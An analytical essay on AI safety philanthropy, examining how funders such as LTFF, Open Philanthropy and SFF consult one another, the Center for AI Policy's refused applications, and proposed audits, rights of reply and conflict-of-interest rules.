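Eleven of the 23 grants met or exceeded expectations, but there was little information about six others, so the true share could be anywhere from 48 to 74 per cent. Those six received more than a third of the money. Sempere first took a lack of public results as a sign of failure, but when he followed up, he learned that some of these grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He also noticed that grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do much better, which supports asking earlier funders what an applicant achieved.

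Even grants that clearly succeed are hard to value. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI safety, and his average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere judged this better than expected but couldn't tell whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor.

The assessment has no category for harm, so it can't show how often grants made things worse. Even if Sempere had looked for harm and found none, 23 grants would be too few to rule it out. If 4 per cent of grants did serious damage, as in one of Chen's hypothetical portfolios, a sample of 23 would include none of them 39 per cent of the time. The assessment also covers only projects that LTFF approved, and doesn't separate those LTFF discussed with other funders from those it judged alone.

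Later checks have been less complete. *Review of past grants*, an outsider's look through EA Funds' database, found reports of what the funds had paid for but no reports of the outcomes. One grant, made in July 2022, gave a company $100,000 for a video game about why it may be hard to build an AI that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, the reviewer could find no mention of the game online. That looks bad, but Sempere's experience is a reason to ask the company before calling the grant a failure. No similar assessment of SFF's grants seems to be public.

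Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* says that the donor-advice organisation evaluated LTFF in 2023 and decided to rely on the fund's judgement. Giving What We Can doesn't extend that conclusion to the Transformative AI Fund, because the new fund has different managers and a different remit. It plans to evaluate the new fund once there is a record of grants to review, most likely in early 2027.

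### An audit a funder could run

A funder could test its own consultations without waiting for researchers. GiveWell, which mainly recommends global health programmes, already checks what organisations did with the money it directed to them, as *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) describes. A funder auditing its consultations would also record what it thought before it asked anyone.

1. Before contacting another funder, the grantmaker writes down whether she would fund the project, how likely it is to achieve its main goal, and how likely it is to do serious harm.
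2. After the conversation, she answers the same questions again. She also notes whether she heard new facts or only a verdict.
3. One year and three years later, someone who hasn't seen her notes finds out what happened. This includes projects that she declined and another funder paid for.
4. The funder compares both sets of forecasts with the results.

Suppose she gives the engineers' library a 10 per cent chance of doing harm, then raises this to 60 per cent after a colleague flags it. A simple way to score a forecast is to square its distance from what happened, counting harm as 1 and no harm as 0. Her error rises from 0.01 to 0.36 if the library does no harm, and falls from 0.81 to 0.16 if it does. One project proves little, but the average change in error over many projects would show whether asking made her forecasts more accurate. She could also average the cases where she heard new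 facts separately from those where she heard only a verdict, to learn whether verdicts alone improve her forecasts.

The funder should decide in advance what counts as harm. This would include a crime that used an attack from the library, or a well-supported complaint that a grantee had mistreated staff. Nobody can tell three years later whether a small research project sped up dangerous AI, and such questions may never be settled, so the audit should record these cases as unresolved instead of harmless.

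The best evidence on false alarms comes from projects that one funder declined and another funded. LTFF would have had many to follow, since many of the projects in Linch's anonymised cases later found money elsewhere. But these projects are not a representative sample. If every funder heeds a warning, the project never happens and nobody learns whether the warning was right. The projects that go ahead despite a warning may be those with the weakest warnings, or the applicants may have fixed the problem. Either would make warnings look less accurate than they are.

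A funder could avoid some of this bias by choosing at random which ordinary grants to consult other funders about, while always consulting them when it already worried that a grant could do harm, but the test would be slow. If 65 per cent of grants succeeded without consultation and 75 per cent succeeded with it, the funder would need about 650 grants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is two and a half years of LTFF's grantmaking at its busiest. Detecting a fall in harmful grants from 4 per cent to 2 per cent would take about 2,300 grants.

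The organisers of a shared round could run a quicker test that doesn't require outcomes. They could divide the evaluators into two groups, give both the same 20 applications, and compare the groups' scores before and after each group discusses them. If the two groups moved closer together, discussion probably brought out something real about the projects, although both groups could still share the same mistake. If agreement rose only within each group, as in the NIH panels, the evaluators were probably just influencing one another. SFF's evaluators already revise their estimates after discussion, so SFF would mainly need to save the original estimates and keep the two groups apart for a few days.

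### Ten flagged projects

Suppose a funder follows ten projects that it flagged as harmful but others funded, and three of them do harm. This suggests that about 30 per cent of its flags are right. With so few projects, however, luck could produce the same result from very different true rates, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 7 to 65 per cent. If the true rate were 7 per cent, there would still be about a 1 in 40 chance that three or more of the ten did harm. If it were 65 per cent, there would be about the same chance that three or fewer did.

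| Flagged projects followed | Proved harmful | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7–65% |
| 30 | 9 | 15–49% |
| 100 | 30 | 21–40% |

In the earlier batch of 100 proposals, 10 per cent were harmful. With three harmful projects among the ten it flagged, the funder can't rule out either that its flags are no better than picking proposals at random or that most of them are right.

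A funder also needs to know what happened to the projects it didn't flag. Suppose three of ten flagged projects and one of ten unflagged projects do harm. If the flags were unrelated to harm, at least three of the four harmful projects would still be in the flagged group 29 per cent of the time. With ten times as many projects and the same proportions, at least three-quarters of the harmful projects would be in the flagged group by chance less than once in a thousand times.

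One funder would take years to collect that many. If it received 878 applications a year, as LTFF once did, and flagged 8 per cent of them, it would flag about 70. If one in seven of those got funding elsewhere, it could follow ten a year, so reaching 100 would take a decade. Five similar funders could pool their records and reach 100 in two years if they all flagged different projects, but they would often flag the same ones, and those duplicates would add no new outcomes.

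To pool their records, funders would need to use the same definition of harm and check projects after the same length of time. They would also need somebody to match the names in their records so that each project counts once, then share the totals without the names. They would have to start with new applications, because a grantmaker who has already heard a colleague's verdict can't reliably remember what she thought before hearing it.

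## Whether consultation shuts out applicants and new funders

Critics of consultation object that a few people who know one another can end a project without giving reasons, and that applicants can't answer criticism they never hear. Better records could show funders whether their warnings were right, but applicants still wouldn't hear those warnings. Critics also object that donors outside this group can't get the information, so they have to follow the group or guess.

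Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants, and that they will soon direct more than $1 billion a year. That would be roughly $17 million to $33 million each. People in such a small field will know one another, and often agree, whether or not they consult. Some defend the small circle because people with a common culture find it easier to share private information. A critic who says consultation shuts people out would have to show that something a funder heard from others changed its decision, and that the applicant had no chance to answer.

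### The Center for AI Policy

The best-documented complaint comes from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied Congress for binding safety rules on the most advanced AI systems. It started in 2023 with money from Lightspeed Grants and private donors. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, recalled that in 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour call. He needed about 80 hours to find each new employee and about one hour to raise the money to pay that person for a year.

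In 2025 the Center for AI Policy's income fell by more than half. By May it had about $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month. In June, after laying off most of its staff, it stopped most of its work. To restart, it would have needed about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000.

Green-Lowe then published the replies he had received from funders.

| Funder | What it told the Center | Whose judgement it mentioned |
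|---|---|---|
| LTFF | A standard rejection in March 2024, without reasons | Nobody's |
| Open Philanthropy | Good policy ideas, but doubts about its political skill and lobbying record | Its own, after several months of correspondence |
| Longview | Good work, but more promising uses for its donors' money | Its own investigations and talks with its donors |
| Macroscopic | No reasons | Its grantmaking advisers |
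| One SFF evaluator | No independent view of Washington | "DC people" |
| Another SFF evaluator | Not enough money for all the better policy groups | The evaluator's own |

One evaluator admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". Green-Lowe never learned who these people were or what they had said. Some other funders told him only that third parties had said the Center wasn't a good use of money. This strongly supports the complaint that applicants can't respond to criticism they never hear.

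The refusals were less uniform than they appear. LTFF rejected the Center at a time when, by Green-Lowe's account, it still had a good reputation among donors. He wrote to the fund again a year later, but his email went to a spam folder. He also listed Manifund among those who had turned the Center down, but someone at Manifund said they hadn't spoken with the Center before. Manifund agreed to pass on at least $50,000 if donors gave that much through its site. SFF had funded the Center, since an evaluator who defers to outsiders can't stop the other evaluators from recommending a grant.

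Before publishing his criticisms, Green-Lowe sent drafts to the five largest institutional funders. Several corrected factual errors, but none showed him a formal standard it had applied to the Center. An LTFF manager doubted that any well-run fund had such a standard, and said LTFF deliberately employed people with different principles. Its managers seemed to disagree about the Center. One thought political advocacy as a whole was unpromising, and another didn't know enough about the group to have an opinion. A third feared that the Center was blurring the difference between the danger of AI wiping out humanity and everyday problems like unreliable software. Green-Lowe pointed him to three articles in which the Center had stated the larger danger plainly, but got no direct answer.

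A former employee gave a less flattering account of the Center. He said it had hired too quickly, put some people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise, and that two members of the founding team had left early. People who knew the funding field told him these failings were the main reason the Center struggled to raise money. He knew of no funder that had refused it funding without at least a brief evaluation, and nobody he spoke to thought the Center had done more harm than good.

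If funders didn't fear the Center would do harm, they had little reason to warn one another about it. But some worry that clumsy lobbying could make AI safety a partisan issue, and they may have had doubts they didn't share with the former employee.

### Researchers who judge lobbyists

Green-Lowe suspected that grantmakers undervalued lobbying because most of them had been researchers. He checked the public biographies of people who worked on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, LTFF and SFF, leaving out SFF's anonymous evaluators. He found one clear expert in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little political experience. He counted each borderline case as half an expert and each of the ten as 15 per cent of one, which gave a total of five experts. He counted 19 researchers by a similar method, or almost four for every political expert.

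The ratio depends heavily on the five borderline cases. There would be 2.2 researchers for each political expert if all five were counted as full political experts, and 8.6 if all five were counted as researchers. Researchers outnumber political experts either way, but Green-Lowe couldn't measure the imbalance very precisely from short biographies.

He also estimated that American AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate, and thought the grantmakers' backgrounds helped to explain this. Their backgrounds may have contributed, but a belief that research matters most could lead someone to become a researcher and later, as a grantmaker, to fund research. Funders also had more researchers than advocates to hire from. Open Philanthropy hired a political expert in April 2025, shortly after it turned down the Center, and Longview advertised for an AI policy specialist that June.

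Funders asked outsiders for advice about politics, but Green-Lowe thought that many of these advisers were too junior, such as first-time congressional fellows who had recently moved to Washington. He also complained that no rule required grantmakers to record when they overruled an expert, so a grantmaker could follow a friend's advice over that of a more experienced stranger without anyone knowing.

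Two LTFF grants show how much it helps applicants to be known. In the report by Bergal and colleagues, Habryka explains why he gave $100,000 to Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of safe AI. He had read little of her main work and hadn't found anyone who could explain it simply, so he relied on good references and on what she had written in other discussions. He also approved $220,000 for Alexander Turner, although he had long doubted the direction of Turner's research. Turner's results had been better than Habryka expected and persuaded him that he was at least partly wrong.

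Habryka was willing to fund someone he disagreed with. But LTFF had funded both researchers before, and he had seen them argue their views in public or in private. A stranger with equally difficult mathematics and no references would probably have been refused.

### Copying, a shared outlook or separate decisions

Several funders may turn down the same group because they copy one another, because they think alike, or because each separately finds a better use for its money. Matching refusals are therefore weak evidence of copying. Suppose five funders each decline 80 per cent of applicants. If they decide independently, 33 per cent of applicants will get five refusals. If four of them copy the first, 80 per cent will, so five refusals are about 2.4 times as likely with copying as without it. If an applicant is weak and each funder would decline it 95 per cent of the time, the ratio falls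 to 1.2.

Public complaints are also a biased sample, because an organisation that gets money from the third funder it asks has no reason to publish the first two refusals.

The replies to the Center contain some evidence that funders deferred to others. One SFF evaluator relied on contacts in Washington, and Macroscopic mentioned advisers. If the contacts and advisers were the same people, several refusals might rest on one opinion. However, Open Philanthropy wrote that the Center's lobbying record was "better than we initially thought", so it had apparently looked at new evidence and changed its mind about part of the case. A funder just repeating someone else's verdict would not have needed to do that.

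A simpler explanation is that the funders had little money they could give to a group like the Center. It was a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that can lobby freely but can't offer donors a tax deduction. Many foundations and donor-advised funds can't easily give to such groups. Open Philanthropy said it therefore set an especially high bar for them, and SFF had announced that it would limit its grants to them. Five funders with the same constraint could all have refused the Center without discussing it. LTFF, whose grants rarely exceeded $200,000, couldn't have covered the Center's $1.6 million annual budget anyway.

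Funders may also have drawn the same conclusion from the same fact. Thomas Larsen, who co-founded the Center and was its first chief executive, left in early 2024, less than a year after it started. As Green-Lowe understood it, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and preferred research and writing. Green-Lowe thought funders gave the departure far too much weight. Larsen had also been a guest manager at LTFF, so news of his departure could easily have reached other grantmakers. Funders could each have taken it as a bad sign without copying one another, and they would then all have made the same mistake if it meant less than they thought.

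More of the refusals seem to have come from funders deciding separately while they were all short of money than from funders copying one another. Hearsay influenced one SFF evaluator and probably some other donors, but nobody has shown that the Center would have survived without it.

Funders could settle much of this from their own files. Dated notes would show whether each funder had doubts before it spoke to anyone else, and the names of its advisers would show whether several refusals came from the same person's advice. To test for a shared outlook, someone could give the same 20 advocacy proposals to experienced lobbyists and to former researchers, without telling either group who had funded them. If the lobbyists consistently liked proposals that the researchers rejected, the researchers' background would be a likely cause, though the lobbyists might have biases of their own.

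A fund that chose at random which applications to discuss with other funders, as in the trial suggested earlier, could also learn whether consultation harms applicants its staff don't know. Suppose that without consultation it accepts 40 per cent of applicants its staff know and 25 per cent of strangers. If it accepts 40 per cent and 15 per cent with consultation, strangers are losing grants because of what other funders say. If the rates are the same with and without consultation, something else leads the fund to favour people its staff know, and ending consultation wouldn't change that.

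### When one funder pays another

Funders can influence one another through money as well as advice. Bergal and colleagues reported that Open Philanthropy supplied about 45 per cent of LTFF's funding in 2022. Open Philanthropy also employed Bergal, who chaired LTFF. Opinions at Open Philanthropy could therefore influence LTFF's decisions through her, through the two funders' regular exchanges about applicants, or through worries about the next year's budget. Bergal told readers not to treat a grant or refusal from LTFF as a sign of what Open Philanthropy would do, but readers could not check how independent the decisions were.

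In 2023 LTFF tried to become more independent. Bergal planned to step down as chair by the end of October. For six months Open Philanthropy offered to add $2 for every $1 that small donors gave, up to $3.5 million. Two-thirds of the money raised this way came from Open Philanthropy, a larger share than before. But small donors now influenced how much LTFF received, and the arrangement was temporary.

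Losing a large donor also leads to refusals unrelated to the applicant. LTFF was unsure of its future income, so it put on hold roughly the weakest 40 per cent of the grants that met its standard. The higher standard it adopted at the end of 2022 would have ruled out 28 per cent of the grants it had made earlier that year.

### Projects passed to other donors

Open Philanthropy sometimes wanted to support work that its main donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, wouldn't pay for. They gave mostly through their foundation, Good Ventures, and also covered the organization's running costs, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy and posts as lukeprog, explained in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024) what happened to the projects they wouldn't fund.

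In the previous year his organisation, Open Philanthropy, had helped move tens of millions of dollars from the more than 20 other philanthropists it advised, some of it to organisations that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. For example, Good Ventures had said it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, so Open Philanthropy recommended those projects to other donors. These donors "decline most of our recommendations", he wrote, but together they often funded the organisations he had in mind.

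A recommended project can be likely to find a funder even if each donor would probably decline it. If 20 donors each have an independent 10 per cent chance of accepting a recommendation, the chance that at least one accepts is 88 per cent. If only three donors care about that kind of work, the chance falls to 27 per cent. Referrals therefore help unusual projects less than projects that suit many donors.

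Habryka, whose own organisation couldn't get money from Open Philanthropy, replied that losing Good Ventures still meant losing a lot of funding. He guessed that most projects passed to other donors went unfunded, though he wouldn't have been surprised if 60 per cent were funded. He thought Good Ventures supplied about 95 per cent of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. lukeprog denied this, particularly for his own team, and said that right-of-centre policy work lacked strong proposals more than it lacked money. Habryka didn't believe that. Neither gave data on how many referred projects found a donor.

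Referrals make applicants less dependent on one donor's tastes, but Open Philanthropy's staff still chose which projects to recommend. An applicant they rejected on merit got no introduction. Their letter to the Center wished it well but didn't offer to introduce it to anyone else. LTFF made few referrals. In the 16 months that Bergal and colleagues cover, it referred two grants, worth $501,000, to other funders and funded 327 itself.

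In 2024 a commenter accused Open Philanthropy of doing more than withholding money. He wrote that it had tried to block or restrain several efforts to explain AI risks to policymakers because it considered the people involved too inexperienced. He didn't name any of them. He thought it had since become less severe, and that some of its gatekeeping might have prevented harm.

### Reasons and replies

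Green-Lowe wanted funders to publish their criteria and score applicants against them. He had spent five years helping American counties choose which homelessness services to fund. A housing programme could earn up to three points for enrolling its clients in health insurance and up to eight for providing as many flats as it had promised. Independent judges scored anything that couldn't be counted, and all the scores were public. He estimated that a funder giving $100 million a year could do this for about $600,000.

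One grantmaker objected that a lobbying group scored on its meetings with Congress would hold pointless meetings. Green-Lowe answered that funders could also score the quality of the meetings, and could overrule the total score if they explained why in writing. The Center would have learned from a scoring system what Open Philanthropy expected of it, and Green-Lowe said he might have turned down the job if he had known. But the Center wouldn't have learned what people in Washington were saying about it unless evaluators also had to record the source of each score.

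A short explanation would take much less time. Ten minutes on each of the roughly 600 applications LTFF turned down in the year to March 2023 would have taken 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of one person's time. LTFF could have told applicants whether their project was outside its field, too weak, too expensive or possibly harmful. Some applicants would have argued, but Green-Lowe said he would probably have accepted a refusal if a funder had told him whom the Center had offended or why its proposals were unrealistic.

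Applicants also need a chance to answer criticism before the decision. SFF passes on its evaluators' anonymous comments and allows one round of follow-up questions, but an applicant who has already been refused gains little from correcting a mistake. A funder could send an applicant the main criticism before deciding and give her a week to reply. Apart Research, an AI safety group that had to raise money at the last minute in 2025, regretted missing the chance to respond to Open Philanthropy's doubts. Green-Lowe later said he would gladly have invited a doubtful funder to one of the Center's meetings with congressional staff.

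The main drawbacks of giving applicants a right of reply are the delay and the risk of exposing sources. If only four people in Washington know enough to criticise a lobbying group's work, its director may guess which of them did. Funders should still let applicants reply to criticism of their work, but should handle complaints about harassment or retaliation separately, as the community health team does.

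AI Safety Camp, an online training programme, is an example of a funding dispute argued in public. It appealed for donations after funders declined to support it. One commenter thought there was a better than 30 per cent chance that the funders had a good reason, and asked whether anyone had written the case against the camp. Critics then pointed to its few published papers, its less selective admissions and one organiser's technical writing. The organisers answered that they deliberately took people whom more selective programmes missed. A former participant guessed that the camp cost about a fiftieth as much as its best-known rival. Donors could weigh both sides, but the organiser had to defend his competence in front of people who might later want to work with him.

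### Old warnings and conflicts of interest

An applicant can fix a problem and still lose grants because of it. The Center reorganised its staff after its early hiring mistakes, so a note written before the reorganisation would have been partly out of date a few months later. If applicants resolve one in five flagged problems each year, only about half of the flags will still be accurate after three years.

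Funders could therefore put an expiry date on each flag. After a year, for example, a funder would have to recheck a concern about a plan or a team before repeating it. Funders could keep well-supported findings of fraud or abuse for longer. Rechecking takes time, and a busy funder might let a true warning lapse, so an expired flag should prompt a new enquiry if the person applies again. The funder could then ask the applicant what had changed.

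Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid in such a small field. One LTFF manager said that managers always stepped aside when the applicant was a romantic partner, very probably when it was an employer or housemate, and probably when it was a close friend. For weaker ties, they normally told their colleagues and still took part. A stricter rule would exclude many of the people who know an applicant's work best, while disclosure takes almost no effort and lets colleagues give that manager's opinion less weight.

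The same rule should cover outside advisers. People who can judge a Washington lobbying group often work for another one, and may be competing for the same money. A funder that asks them for advice should find out whether they have applied for a grant and record the answer next to their opinion.

Some commenters also suspected that funders with investments in AI companies avoid groups that want to slow those companies down. Tallinn is a counterexample, since he invested early in Anthropic and his money supported the Center. One case can't rule out this bias in other funders, but applicants could judge the risk better if funders published their large holdings.

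### Letting new funders in

In May 2025 one donor thought giving the Center $10,000 might be the best use of his money, slept on it and donated. Another commenter on the Center's appeal was much more hesitant. He warned that major funders usually know more than the public and rarely publish their criticisms, so anyone who gives after they have all declined risks adverse selection. Both reasoned sensibly from what they knew, but neither could read the letters from Open Philanthropy and Longview because Green-Lowe hadn't published them yet.

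Lightcone Commons wouldn't solve this for small donors, since it admits only those who give at least $100,000 a year. Applicants could sign a form that lets any funder who declined them explain why to a donor the applicant names. Green-Lowe would presumably have signed one, since he later published the letters himself. Funders would still have to leave out what they had heard in confidence, and applicants might feel they had to sign because refusing would look suspicious. But a donor could get the reasons without knowing anyone at the funder.

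Donors can also pay for their own evaluation. Green-Lowe thought a professional analyst could write criteria and run one grant round in about three months for $50,000. A donor with $100,000 would have only half left to give, so the analyst would have to find grants that did twice as much good per dollar to make up for the cost. With $1 million, the grants would only have to be about 5 per cent better. Several small donors could share an analyst, but they would all be relying on one person's judgement.

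The field could also train more grantmakers. *What's wrong with grantmaking?* (Kim, 2026) describes work on a course for AI safety grantmakers at BlueDot. Kim has been recruiting experienced grantmakers to help develop it, though they may also pass on their preferences. One commenter on Hazell's article suggested bringing in grantmakers from other fields, who would need to learn about AI but already know how to assess a proposal. Others have proposed recruiting from different countries and academic disciplines, so that grantmakers have different blind spots.
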